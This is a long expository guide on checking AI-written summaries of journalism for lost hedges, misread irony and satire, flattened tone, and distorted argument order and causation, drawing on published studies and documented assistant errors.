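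The study's strangest result, shown in the right-hand column of the table, is that asking for accuracy almost doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. The plain prompt asked for a summary of the main findings, while the accuracy prompt told the model to "stay faithful to the source material" and "not introduce any inaccuracies", as quoted in Times Higher Education. The odds were an estimated 1.9 times as high with the accuracy prompt, but the plausible range runs from 1.1 to 3.3, so the true effect could be slight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that improved. A prompt telling models to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

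Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which tends to make them think of one. They didn't test this explanation, and they tried only one wording of the instruction.

Belem and colleagues tested newer models and found that instructions helped somewhat. They had models rewrite scientific findings as news, and the strength of the claim changed in 64% of the rewrites on average. This fell to 42% when they told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty of the original. With the instruction about certainty, the models also strengthened and weakened claims about equally often. The two results can both be right, since the studies used different wording, models and tasks, and measured different things. It seems safe to conclude that a summary still needs checking even when the prompt includes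 a general request for accuracy.

The studies also have conflicting results on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. At temperature 0, where the model takes the most probable word each time, Peters and Chin-Yee found much less overgeneralisation, while Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty. Most chatbot users can't change this setting.

### What carries over to journalism

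Summaries of journalism probably lose limits on scope too, as summaries of papers do. A summary can turn "the eleven nurses who agreed to talk" into "nurses", or "the three streets I visited" into "the city", as easily as it can drop "in this trial" from a paper's "patients in this trial". It can also turn a description into advice. For example, a writer may describe how one family gave up their phones without suggesting that anyone else should. That change was rare in the four older models for which Peters and Chin-Yee give a breakdown, appearing in at most 5% of summaries.

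The coding of tense works badly for journalism. Newspaper headlines routinely describe past events in the present tense, and a summary sentence such as "The article describes a town that no longer trusts employers" uses the present tense without generalising anything. Changes of tense were common in the older models' summaries, so the percentages in the table would probably be lower under a coding designed for journalism.

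Abstracts are also shorter than features and usually say in a few adjacent sentences whom the researchers studied and what they found. A feature may mention only once, in its second scene, that all the interviewees came from one support group. The summary of a feature also has to leave out far more. Both differences make it easier to lose a limit on scope, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with features.

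A smaller study comes closer to reporting. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. Half were news articles, and most of the rest were legal documents. They asked each tool questions ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. Twelve of the 40 answers contained something the documents did not support.

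Few of the errors involved invented names or numbers. More often, the tools turned tentative or attributed statements into definite ones, or added confident remarks about a document's intended readers. ChatGPT once explained a possible ban as an American response in kind to Chinese policy, a motive that was not in the source it cited. One researcher coded all 40 answers, which are too few to give a reliable error rate. But the errors resemble those in the science summaries, and most of the documents were the kind a reporter would use.

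### Certainty in newer models

The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old. Belem and colleagues tested models in use in 2026 and measured certainty directly. They took 397 one-sentence scientific findings and had models either paraphrase each one or rewrite it as if reporting it in The New York Times. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. It compared each pair twice, once in each order. Its verdicts were closer to the average human judgement than a typical human judge's were.

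In the news rewrites, Gemini 3.5 Flash made the finding more certain 50% of the time and less certain 20% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 32% and 24%. Most models in the study raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 raised it 15% of the time and lowered it 31% of the time. A checker who looks only for added certainty would miss most of GPT-5.4's changes.

News style accounts for part of this. The small Claude and Gemini models tended to replace the paper's own phrasing with "Scientists have discovered", which removes the hedge and uses a stronger verb. But five mostly small models also changed the strength of claims in 38% to 64% of cases when paraphrasing plainly, a task that doesn't call for such changes. Tentative findings were affected most, with four of the five models making them more certain between half and three-quarters of the time.

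Besides sentence rewriting, Belem and colleagues tested tasks on whole documents, including summarising academic abstracts. They matched the claims in each output to those in the source and found that 15% to 25% had changed in strength. Increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These figures are the most relevant to article summaries but also the least secure, because the researchers had not yet checked this scoring method against human judgements.

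The losses can build up when a model rewrites its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 made sentences from radiology reports more certain in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first rewrite. A reader who gets a summary of a summary should therefore compare it with the original article, not the summary in between.

### Do human editors do any better?

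One could argue that it's unfair to blame software for dropping hedges, because human editors have long cut them too, and headline writers have room for almost none. According to studies cited by Belem and colleagues, around 30% of scientific findings become inflated as people pass them on through the media. Thelwall's results suggest that many researchers drop some of their caution when they write an abstract.

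In direct comparisons, though, people did better than models. For the 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries by human experts from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. These did not generalise significantly more than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human summaries. Belem and colleagues also applied their measure to real news sentences about the findings their models had rewritten. Of the news sentences, 24% differed from the original in certainty, compared with between 40% and 75% of the models' rewrites.

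Neither comparison is quite fair. Specialists write NEJM Journal Watch for other specialists, and a university press office that wants attention might do much worse. The journalists who wrote the news sentences may have known more than the paper's single sentence contained, and they were not trying to preserve its exact meaning. Still, the human summaries show that a short text can keep the limits stated in its source.

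Headlines are a weaker precedent for AI summaries than they seem, because a reader who doubts a headline can find the missing "may" a few lines below it. Many people read an AI summary instead of the article.

### When the article says that nobody knows

None of these studies measured how summaries handle admissions that something is unknown. The best evidence comes from comments by journalists who rated AI assistants' answers for the EBU. A BBC evaluator complained that Gemini, "like all the summaries", failed to give a simple and accurate "we don't know". It offered an explanation instead, where a good journalist would have set out the limits of what is known.

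The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. When Finland's Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

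A subtler mistake is to treat missing information as a denial. Perplexity found nothing on 1tv.ge, the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but its answer was that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". Summaries of long articles can contain the same mistake. If a profile of a doctor doesn't mention any earlier complaints, the summary shouldn't state that there were none.

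The assistants' tone makes such errors harder to notice. GPB's journalists wrote that the assistants "mimic journalistic authority – without journalistic rigor", and singled out ChatGPT and Gemini for answers that read like polished news articles. The EBU gives no rate for over-confidence, which was not among the criteria the journalists scored. Asking why something happened also invites an explanation more directly than asking for a summary does.

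Many long articles set out to answer a question, and some end without an answer. A writer may spend a year trying to learn who leaked a document and finish with two suspects and no proof. A summary that names the more likely suspect has changed the article's conclusion, even if it adds "probably". Before reading the summary, the checker should list the questions the article leaves open, then check that the summary doesn't answer any of them.

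### Spoken doubt and polite hedges

Long articles contain a lot of quoted speech, and people hedge differently when they speak than when they write. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) studied transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos on medical topics in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*. They had a small model, Qwen2 7B, summarise the transcripts, then compared how often hedges occurred in the transcripts and the summaries, relative to length.

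Conversational hedges, the Japanese equivalents of "kind of", "I feel that" and "I wonder", became much rarer. Formal hedges, such as "probably" and "it is considered that", became more common, but this increase was smaller than the drop in conversational ones. The summaries lost the hesitancy of speech and read more like polished explanation, but they did not simply become more assertive, because words that express certainty also became rarer.

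This may affect how far readers trust a source. The researchers had another model classify the 74 videos, of which 64 were misleading, as sound or misleading. It classified 1 of the 64 as sound when given the full transcripts, and 32 when given the summaries. However, with the full transcripts it also classified 6 of the 10 sound videos as misleading, so it may have been biased towards that answer. The experiment tested a model, and people may react to the summaries differently.

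In an article, the equivalent is a witness who says, "I feel like it was maybe a Tuesday." A summary that gives the day as Tuesday presents an uncertain memory as fact.

But some hedges don't express doubt. Thelwall notes that they can convey modesty as well as caution or uncertainty, and in speech they are often just polite. A columnist who writes, "Perhaps the council would care to explain where the money went," clearly wants an explanation, so the summary can say that she demands one.

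To tell a polite hedge from one that expresses doubt, the checker can imagine asking the speaker, "Are you sure?" If the speaker would say "Of course", the hedge is politeness and can be cut. If the speaker would say "Not entirely", as the witness who mentioned Tuesday probably would, the summary has to keep the hedge or use another of the same strength. Often the same person says the same thing without a hedge elsewhere in the article, which settles the matter.

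A polite phrase can also express a real judgement. An engineer who would be "a little surprised" if a bridge lasted the winter expects it to fail. The summary doesn't need her phrasing, but it should report that she doubts the bridge will last. "The bridge may last the winter" leaves out her doubt, and "the bridge will fail" makes her sound certain. "Allegedly" means that nobody has proved the accusation, so the summary should keep it for as long as that is true, even if the word looks like a newspaper's formal habit.

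When a writer uses several hedges together, as in "this may possibly suggest", the summary can keep just one, as in "this may mean", which is shorter and just as doubtful.

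## Checking humour, irony and voice

Long articles can contain jokes, irony, satire and exaggeration, which, like polite hedges, aren't meant literally. Some also have a narrator whom the reader should doubt. The writer trusts the reader to recognise these, but a summary can repeat the words and lose the intended meaning.

### How to run the check

The checker reads the article first and marks every passage whose literal meaning differs from what the writer intended. When a passage is hard to classify, it helps to imagine a fact-checker asking the writer for evidence. Suppose a column about late trains claims that the transport minister has now apologised to every passenger in the country individually. The columnist would have a source for the number of cancelled trains but would find it absurd to be asked for evidence of the apologies, so the checker marks only the claim about the apologies.

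The checker writes the intended meaning beside each marked passage in a few plain words, such as "he keeps apologising and nothing improves". The summary has to match this note, not the original wording. It might omit the passage, convey its meaning (plainly or with a label such as "jokes that"), or present it as literally true.

A literal reading is the worst result because it creates a false statement. The harm depends on the type of humour. A summary that takes an exaggeration literally usually gets the writer's attitude right but overstates the problem, while one that takes ironic praise literally reverses the writer's opinion. For example, it might report that a column admires a minister's punctuality when the column was mocking him as "a martyr to punctuality".

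A summary that omits a joke is usually just less enjoyable to read. But it also loses meaning when the writer makes a point only through the joke, and some columnists never state a criticism directly. A summary of the train column that kept the cancellation figures and dropped every joke would read like a report on railway statistics. Before accepting an omission, the checker should see whether the joke's point appears elsewhere in the article and, if it doesn't, whether the summary needs it.

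A summary can also mistake fact for humour, because real events can sound like satire. Writing that a journalist "jokes" about something she reported as fact misrepresents her.

### Narrators who shouldn't be trusted

In Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, a calm, reasonable speaker recommends that poor families in Ireland sell their children as food. The summary "Swift argues that the poor should sell their children as food" attributes the claim to the author and keeps the speaker's certainty, but it is still wrong because Swift was attacking people who talked about the poor in this way. Literary critics call such a speaker an unreliable narrator. Modern journalism has milder versions, such as the travel writer who plays the fool or the columnist who pretends to agree with an opponent.

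*Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) collects signs of unreliability from literary theory. Narrators may admit to a poor memory, protest too much or contradict themselves. Another character may give a different account of the same events. Some narrators fit a familiar type, such as the naive observer who doesn't understand what he is describing. Ten people with degrees in English literature looked for these signs in 817 short first-person texts, including blog posts, hotel reviews and fiction. Pairs of readers agreed well (0.71 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect), but they needed about five minutes per text, even though most texts were only a few hundred words long. The task was very hard for the six language models tested.

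For journalism, the contradictions are probably the most useful sign. Brei and colleagues also count phrases such as "I think" and "it seems that", but in a reported article these usually show that the writer is being careful.

### Satire presented as evidence

The clearest documented cases come from the EBU study of AI assistants. In June 2025 Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini's answer relied partly on "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical Radio France segment. It cited the segment for the claim that Musk had "allegedly" given the salute, and quoted a lewd pun about his right arm as if it were a witness's description.

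Although this answer names its source and includes a hedge, as the two previous checks require, it misleads readers by never saying that the source was a comedy segment. They would assume that Radio France had reported the claim as news. Radio France's evaluator objected that the chatbot was spreading false information under the broadcaster's name. The link would not have helped readers, because it led to a video from The Telegraph.

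Radio France also asked why people hate Tesla, and Perplexity based part of its answer on a satirical column. Perplexity stated that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can now provoke hostile reactions and even shame the owner. The rest of the answer was factual, and nothing marked this part as satire. This case is harder to correct than Gemini's because satire often contains a sincere point. The columnist may well believe the car has become a political symbol and have invented the dinner to illustrate it. A good summary would attribute the belief to the columnist and either omit the dinner or call it a joke.

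In a third case, from the EBU toolkit, the Dutch broadcasters asked about Musk's salute, and Perplexity linked to De Speld without mentioning that it is a satirical news site.

The EBU did not count how often this happened. All its questions were serious, so satire should rarely have come up. The toolkit treats these cases as a poor choice of source, which is right for an assistant answering a factual question but doesn't help someone who has chosen a satirical column to summarise. The summary should identify the piece as satire in its first sentence. The label is easy to lose because the word "humour" often appears only in a page heading, which someone pasting the article into a chatbot may not copy.

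### Whether newer models get the joke

The best current models can explain satire very well when told that it is satire. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) collected 500 articles from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site, and 500 from The Onion, an American one. They told the models the articles were satire and asked what real event or habit each one mocked and how the satire worked. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

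On a sample of 100 Australian articles, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.5 for identifying the target and 5.0 for the explanation. The four small open models averaged about 2 for the target. Roughly half of their answers got the lowest score, often because the model had treated the article's invented people and events as real. One story was about a woman who pauses her scrolling to announce that she will read 20 books this year. A small model described her as a real person with 38,000 Instagram followers and a job in recruitment. In another answer, a small model took literally an article's joke that Canada was a struggling nation at the Winter Olympics.

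Gupta and colleagues compared the scoring model's ratings with human ratings for only 50 answers, all from one small model. The scoring model was stricter than the human raters, but it may have given higher scores to long, well-structured answers, so the near-perfect scores are a little uncertain.

The bigger problem is that the instructions revealed that the articles were satirical. A model that can explain a joke when someone points it out might still summarise the same article as if it were sincere when nobody does. The articles were also satirical throughout, whereas a feature may contain three ironic sentences among five thousand sincere words, and these are much easier to miss. Nobody seems to have measured how often current models take such sentences literally when they summarise.

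A human checker can borrow a method from the study. The researchers had the small models name the satirical technique, state what the article presents on the surface, state what the writer believes, and explain the difference. This improved the explanations in all eight comparisons. It did little to stop the models from treating invented people as real, so the checker should separately check whether each person and event in a satirical passage is real.

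Irony is probably harder for models outside standard English. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026), which tested sentences that mix languages, the mid-sized model Gemma 4 31B was right 62% of the time without special training and 74% with it. *The Register Gap* (2026), a paper on public discussion in Nigeria, points out that a switch from Standard English into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm. Tests built only from English text don't capture this. A summary in uniform Standard English would remove the signal even if it translated every word correctly. A checker should therefore look closely at any passage where the writer or a speaker suddenly changes register.

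### Subtext and the writers' verdict

Subtext is meaning that a writer implies without stating, and the writer is best placed to judge whether a summary conveys it. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine experienced writers, who supplied 25 unpublished short stories, so the models could not have seen the stories or any commentary on them beforehand. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B each wrote summaries of about 400 to 500 words, and the writers rated the summaries of their own stories from 1 to 4 for coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis. Automatic scores matched these ratings poorly, so software could not have replaced the writers.

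| Model | Share with top rating for faithfulness | Average of all ratings, reliable narrator | Average of all ratings, unreliable narrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44% | 3.45 | 3.28 |
| Claude 2.1 | 30% | 3.29 | 2.89 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8% | 2.60 | 2.45 |

For all three models, over half the summaries got less than full marks for faithfulness. The study describes all of these as containing mistakes, though the second-highest rating was for summaries that were mostly accurate with some unclear details. But seven of the writers also marked individual errors, and even the summaries with top marks averaged almost one faithfulness error. So the number of summaries with an error could be higher or lower than the ratings suggest.

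Many of the errors concerned what characters felt or did. In one story, a narrator on a mountain summit says that "the cold settled into me", meaning that he or she dies there. A summary reported that the narrator had decided to stay there. Another narrator claims to want a "small, normal life" and says that a woman he has met is just like him, though he also says that she loves travelling. GPT-4 stated as fact that the two shared a desire for a simple life, although the story gives readers good reason to doubt the narrator.

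All three models scored lower on stories with unreliable narrators, but the differences are small and only ten stories had such a narrator, so chance may explain part of the gap. The writers' comments are more persuasive. One said that a Claude summary represented everything in the text accurately, but that the subtext was "either incorrectly interpreted or missing". The good summaries impressed the writers just as strongly, and one said a summary contained something about the story that even its author hadn't found.

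These models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with current ones. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) offers a partial update. It compared summaries of 25 famous books that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. Having the text usually helped, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the summaries from memory were often better, probably because the models had learned from published interpretations of those books. A new feature article has no such commentary, so the model has to infer the subtext from the article alone.

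Fiction is also a harder test than most journalism, because short stories often leave their meaning unstated on purpose, while most journalists want a general audience to understand them. The results probably apply best to personal essays and to profiles in which the writer uses the subject's own words to make them look bad. If a profile quotes an executive calling himself humble four times in one lunch, the writer is implying that he isn't, and a summary that describes him as humble has missed the irony.

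### The shouting match

Tone can also carry information about events. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Study Guide Supremacy* (2025), a writer describes getting the news from ChatGPT for several weeks. On the first day, 28 February 2025, Volodymyr Zelensky met Donald Trump in the Oval Office. The writer listened to a recording in which Trump yelled, reporters laughed at a question about Zelensky's clothes, and Vice President JD Vance asked whether Zelensky had said "thank you" once. The exchange seemed to the writer like a humiliation ritual.

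ChatGPT's account was a bulleted list of the parts of Trump's peace plan, including "Immediate Ceasefire", "Minerals Deal" and "Conditional Military Aid". It never mentioned that anyone had raised his voice. The writer found the language so noncommittal that it seemed like "lying by omission". When they asked for direct quotations from Zelensky, ChatGPT gave "Thank you so much".

This is one person's experience, mostly with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. The essay also omits the question that produced the list. If the writer had asked about the peace plan, a list of its parts would have been a reasonable answer. ChatGPT's news digest that day did call the meeting "contentious", though that word hardly suggests shouting.

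Even so, the example shows how a summary can lose a fact by losing the tone. Whether the leaders of two countries shouted at each other is as much a fact as what they proposed, and knowing it helps the reader a good deal in judging whether the proposals will succeed.

The essay's other main example is less convincing. In March the writer asked a newer model, GPT-4.5, about Mahmoud Khalil, a Palestinian activist whom US immigration officers had arrested. ChatGPT explained that his detention was administrative and that he had not been charged with a crime. The writer objected to this "dry, procedural language" for something that journalists had called an abduction, and described ChatGPT as "an averaging machine" that pulled every voice towards the centre. But "abduction" is a judgement about the arrest. A summary of an article that uses the word should report it and say who used it. ChatGPT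 was answering a general question about Khalil, so it didn't need to adopt the word. It did leave out the alarm in much of the coverage, which it could have reported in a sentence.

### How often summaries change the sentiment or framing

The best measurements show that language models change tone in both directions, rather than always making text sound calmer, as the essay might suggest. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews. GPT-4o mini then classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The classification changed in about 22% of all cases, and in 22% to 26% of the interviews, depending on the model.

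Between 11% and 16% of the interview summaries were neutral when the original was positive or negative. Another 10% to 12% were positive or negative when the original was neutral, and most of those were negative. Less than 1% switched between positive and negative. In the product review summaries, the most common change was a flattening from positive to neutral.

All four models were small or old, including GPT-3.5, and some of the changes must be classifier errors. Sentiment is also a crude substitute for tone. A classifier that misses irony would label "a martyr to punctuality" as praise, and if the summary also praised the minister, the pair would count as consistent.

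Framing is broader than sentiment and means presenting facts so as to favour one reading of them, through emphasis, omission or loaded words. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. It used the votes of three language models to decide whether each summary was framed, then adjusted the results using 320 summaries that an expert had labelled. In one example, the BBC's own summary said that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A system wrote that the country faced "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals". This left out the surprising detail, which animals the meat came from, and added the claim that there was a scandal.

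In political news, about 53% of the human summaries were framed, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded that. In health and science the human figure was 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. The models, such as GPT-4, dated from 2024 or earlier. The study compared their summaries with human summaries, not with the articles, so it can't show which were more faithful. If a BBC article did describe a scandal, a summary that mentions one is accurate. A checker can look for loaded words in the summary, such as "scandal", "crisis" and "row", and see whether the article contains them or an equivalent.

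### Is a neutral tone a fault?

Many readers want a summary so they can get the information without the columnist's jokes and style. They may be in a hurry or dislike the style, and they can still read the article if they want to. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* cites several large comparisons in which people judged language models' news summaries to be about as good as human ones. The raters judged ordinary news, where voice matters less, but they evidently didn't find the plain style a serious defect.

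Keeping the source's tone can also do harm. When Radio-Canada asked where the 2026 World Cup would take place, Copilot used only material from FIFA, the tournament's organiser, and called it a "historic event for global football". The EBU report quotes Radio-Canada's complaint that promotional sources had made the answer promotional. Gemini's answer was worse for keeping the comedy segment's tone by using the pun about Musk's arm.

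The argument against neutral summaries is that readers rely on tone to know how to take a piece. A summary that turns mockery into mild concern misrepresents the writer's opinion. Neutral summaries may also do wider harm if they make every writer sound the same. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that language models' summaries had a less varied vocabulary and simpler sentence structures than human ones. This is consistent with the complaint that AI summaries sound alike, but it doesn't prove that they lose more of an author's voice, since a human summary needn't imitate the author either.

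*Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), a paper on how news articles portray people, used one prompt that asked for a neutral summary and another that told the model to "mirror the language and implicit bias of the article itself". The second prompt may be useful to a researcher studying bias, but it would be a poor choice for most readers, because they could not tell which loaded words came from the author and which came from the model's imitation of the author.

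A summary can usually satisfy both kinds of reader by describing the article's tone in neutral language. "In a mocking column, Osei argues" is only four words longer than "Osei argues". "Trump and Vance berated Zelensky in front of reporters" plainly describes what happened and is far more informative than "contentious". ChatGPT's list was at fault for leaving out the shouting, which it could have reported in equally neutral language.

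A short quotation gives readers a better sense of the writer's voice than an imitation does. The quotation should be typical of the piece, and the line that a model or an editor finds funniest often isn't. An ironic quotation needs to be labelled as ironic, because a reader who sees only "a martyr to punctuality" doesn't have the surrounding sentences that made the joke obvious.

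## Checking the order and logic of the argument

A summary can name the right speakers, keep their doubts and convey the tone, and still misreport the argument. An argument depends on how the parts of an article relate to each other. A paragraph may support, limit or overturn the one before it. Often the only sign of this relationship is a "but" or the paragraph's position, and a summary can easily lose both.

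### How to run the check

The checker writes one line for each paragraph of a short essay, or for each scene or section of a long feature. Each line records what that part does rather than what it is about. For example, the checker would write "gives evidence that the bypass hurt trade" instead of "traffic figures."

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) labelled the paragraphs of opinion essays by their role in the argument. Their eight labels are a good starting list: thesis, support, counterclaim, rebuttal, concession, reframing, implication and proposal. Feature articles also need two more labels, "opens a question" and "reverses what came before".

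Next, the checker draws an arrow from each part to the part it bears on and labels it with a word such as "proves", "answers" or "limits". The checker then looks for the same connections in the summary. Most will be missing because a short text has room for only a few parts. A missing connection is a concern if the summary kept both of the parts it joined, or kept only the part that the writer was arguing against.

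### Central and supporting units

Linguists have a fuller system for drawing these arrows, called rhetorical structure theory (RST), which William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out in 1988. It grew out of a project on computer programs that write text, because the team could find no existing theory detailed enough to guide one.

RST mostly describes a text as pairs of neighbouring passages. In each pair, the nucleus is more central to the writer's purpose, the satellite supports it, and a named relation connects the two. The RST site's *Intro to RST* lists more than twenty relations, but four are enough for most summaries.

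| Relation | Nucleus | Satellite | Typical error in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A claim | Information that makes the claim more believable | The claim seems to have no support |
| Antithesis | An idea the writer favours | An idea the writer rejects | The rejected idea seems to be the writer's |
| Concession | A point the writer affirms | A point that seems to conflict with it, but that the writer also accepts | The admission seems to be the main point |
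| Condition | Something that depends on the satellite | The circumstance it depends on | The outcome seems certain |

Antithesis and concession are easy to confuse because a writer can introduce either with "but" or "although". The checker can tell them apart by asking whether the writer believes the satellite, the less central of the two claims.

A summary can usually drop a supporting statement and keep the main point, but keeping the supporting statement without the main point is dangerous. Conditions are an exception because the main point depends on them. If an article says "The school will close if the council cuts its grant," a summary that says only "The school will close" misreports it.

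The relation between statements is part of what a text communicates, even if no word expresses it. The RST site analyses a magazine abstract that says Darwin saw himself as a geologist and contributed significantly to geology. Readers understand the contribution as evidence that he worked as a geologist, though the abstract never says so. A summary could list the two facts as separate bullets and lose this reasoning.

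Careful readers sometimes draw different diagrams of the same text, and the theory allows for this. If a passage supports two readings, the checker should accept a summary that fits either.

### A rejected view becomes a finding

Suppose an essay about a small town contains these sentences, each at the start of its own paragraph.

| Sentence in the essay | What it does |
|---|---|
| The bypass killed the high street. | States a view that the writer will reject |
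| Traffic through the centre fell by 40% in a year. | Supports the bypass theory |
| Eleven shops closed within three years. | Supports the bypass theory |
| That is the story everyone here tells, and it is wrong. | Rejects the bypass theory |
| Nine of the eleven shopkeepers had given notice before the road opened. | Supports the rejection |
| Rents had doubled in two years. | Supports the writer's own explanation |
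| Rent emptied the high street. | States the writer's conclusion |
| The bypass did finish off one café, which lived on lorry drivers. | Concedes a point to the bypass theory |

A reader asks for the key points and gets this list:

- The bypass killed the high street.
- Traffic through the centre fell by 40% in a year.
- Eleven shops closed within three years.
- Rents had doubled in two years.

Every bullet copies a sentence from the essay, so a checker who looks them up one at a time will pass all four. But anyone who reads only the list will think the writer blames the bypass. In RST's terms, the list keeps the satellite of an antithesis and its evidence but drops the nucleus. The list includes the rent figure but not its link to the conclusion, so the figure looks like one more of the town's troubles.

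Checking attribution helps only partly. A checker who reads as far as "the story everyone here tells" will see that the first bullet must be attributed to someone, and may change it to "Residents say the bypass killed the high street". Readers of the summary still won't know that the writer thinks the residents are wrong. A better summary is "The writer rejects the local belief that the bypass killed the high street and blames rising rents." It is also shorter, at 17 words to the four bullets' 28.

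The list format probably encourages this error, because separate bullets have no natural place for "but" or "because". The checker can join the bullets with such words. If the checker can't tell which word belongs between two bullets, the reader won't know how they connect either.

### Late reversals and concessions

Writers often put a reversal late, so a summary that relies too much on the opening will miss it. Alessa and colleagues give the example of a product review that starts with praise and ends with criticism. They divided each source text into thirds and measured how closely the summary resembled each one. On average, summaries of news interviews resembled the first third most, but the differences were small. Between 4% and 6% of these summaries resembled the first third more than the middle third by a set margin.

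This is weak evidence about lost endings. An opening often introduces the whole subject, so even a good summary may resemble it. The 4% to 6% figure also comes from comparing the opening only with the middle, so it would not count a summary that covered both but ignored the ending.

Some evidence suggests the opposite. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) tested how well eight small open models preserved the arguments in 1,049 Canadian legal opinions. The opinions averaged about 4,400 words and the human summaries about 270, a ratio close to that for a summarised feature article. Experts had labelled the issues, reasons and conclusions in each case. Elaraby and Litman split the important arguments into single facts and had another model check whether each fact appeared in the summary.

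On a sample of 100 court cases, the models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, so a reader would be more likely to learn who won than why. The models may not cover conclusions as well in journalism, because a court has to state its ruling plainly, while an essayist may reverse the argument with a single scene or an ironic last line.

Across all the cases, the models left out 28% to 47% of the important facts but got only 3% to 6% wrong. The best model's coverage score was 0.73, compared with 0.98 for the human summaries. This comparison favors the human summaries, because the list of arguments that counted as important seems to have come from them.

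If a summary does include the reversal, the checker should read that sentence especially carefully. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that small models' long summaries tended to become less faithful near the end, where a summary that follows the article's order would put the reversal.

A promoted concession is harder to notice than a missing reversal because the writer does accept the point. A summary of the bypass essay might say, "The writer acknowledges that the bypass put a local café out of business." If that sentence comes first or takes up a third of the summary, the essay seems to be about damage from the road. The checker should compare how prominent the point is in the article and in the summary.

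There is only indirect evidence that models tend to do this. When Kim and colleagues had five leading models write opinion essays on yes-or-no questions, 63% of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76% of essays by people. A model that prefers balance might also give a concession as much room as the claim it limits, but the experiment didn't test summarising.

### Wrong order and wrong cause

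Features often tell events out of order. An investigation may open with police arresting a dam inspector, then go back two years to her warnings that the dam was unsafe. If the summary reads "Police arrested the inspector, who then complained about the dam", it makes a whistleblower look like a suspect trying to discredit her accusers. The checker can catch this error by listing the main events in the order they happened and comparing that list with the order a reader would infer from the summary.

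The EBU's toolkit has a category for chronology errors, which includes mixing up different editions of the same event, such as the 2017 and 2019 UK elections. Both of its examples are outdated answers. Gemini, in an answer to Radio France, treated Donald Trump's re-election as hypothetical after he had already won. In June 2025, Copilot told the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne that the two delayed NASA astronauts "are expected to return to Earth in February" 2025, though they were already home.

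A faithful summary of an old article can mislead in the same way. If an article published in January says the astronauts will return in February, a summary that repeats this in June needs to give the article's date.

Causes need a separate check, because a summary can put events in the right order and still invent a link between them, as Copilot did with Elon Musk's salute and resignation. The toolkit's other, subtler example is ChatGPT's claim to Radio-Canada that Trump's "tariff escalation caused a stock market crash in April 2025". The evaluator replied that the cause was the announcement of "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April, not the escalating dispute with Canada and Mexico. A quick check would probably have passed the sentence, because tariffs were involved either way.

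RST has separate relations for sequence and cause, and it distinguishes causes that work through someone's deliberate action from those that don't. According to the bypass essay, rent emptied the high street. A summary that says "Landlords raised rents to empty the high street" keeps the cause but adds an intention. The checker can underline every "because", "so", "led to" and "prompted" in the summary and look for where the article makes the same connection. "After" is worth checking too, since readers often take it to mean "because of".

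Short, simple sentences need this check as much as long ones. In *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, Zhong and Litman (2025) used software to draw RST diagrams of summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Annotators had marked the errors in 3,138 sentences from these summaries. Sentences with several discourse units were more likely to contain errors in general, but not errors in how statements connect, such as a wrong order or cause. Of the sentences with connection errors, 23% had only one unit, the same share as among sentences with no errors.

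Software may not catch these errors reliably. *LongNovel* (2026) tests how well models detect unfaithful summaries of novels, and its eight error types include errors of time and cause. On source texts of about 16,000 tokens (very roughly 12,000 English words), the best single models scored about 79%, where guessing would score 50%. That score covers all eight types, so the score for time and cause alone could be different.

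### The neglected middle

The middle of a feature often holds the material that complicates its thesis, such as the best counterargument or the witness who disagrees. If a summary draws mainly on the beginning and end, the article will seem simpler and more one-sided than it is.

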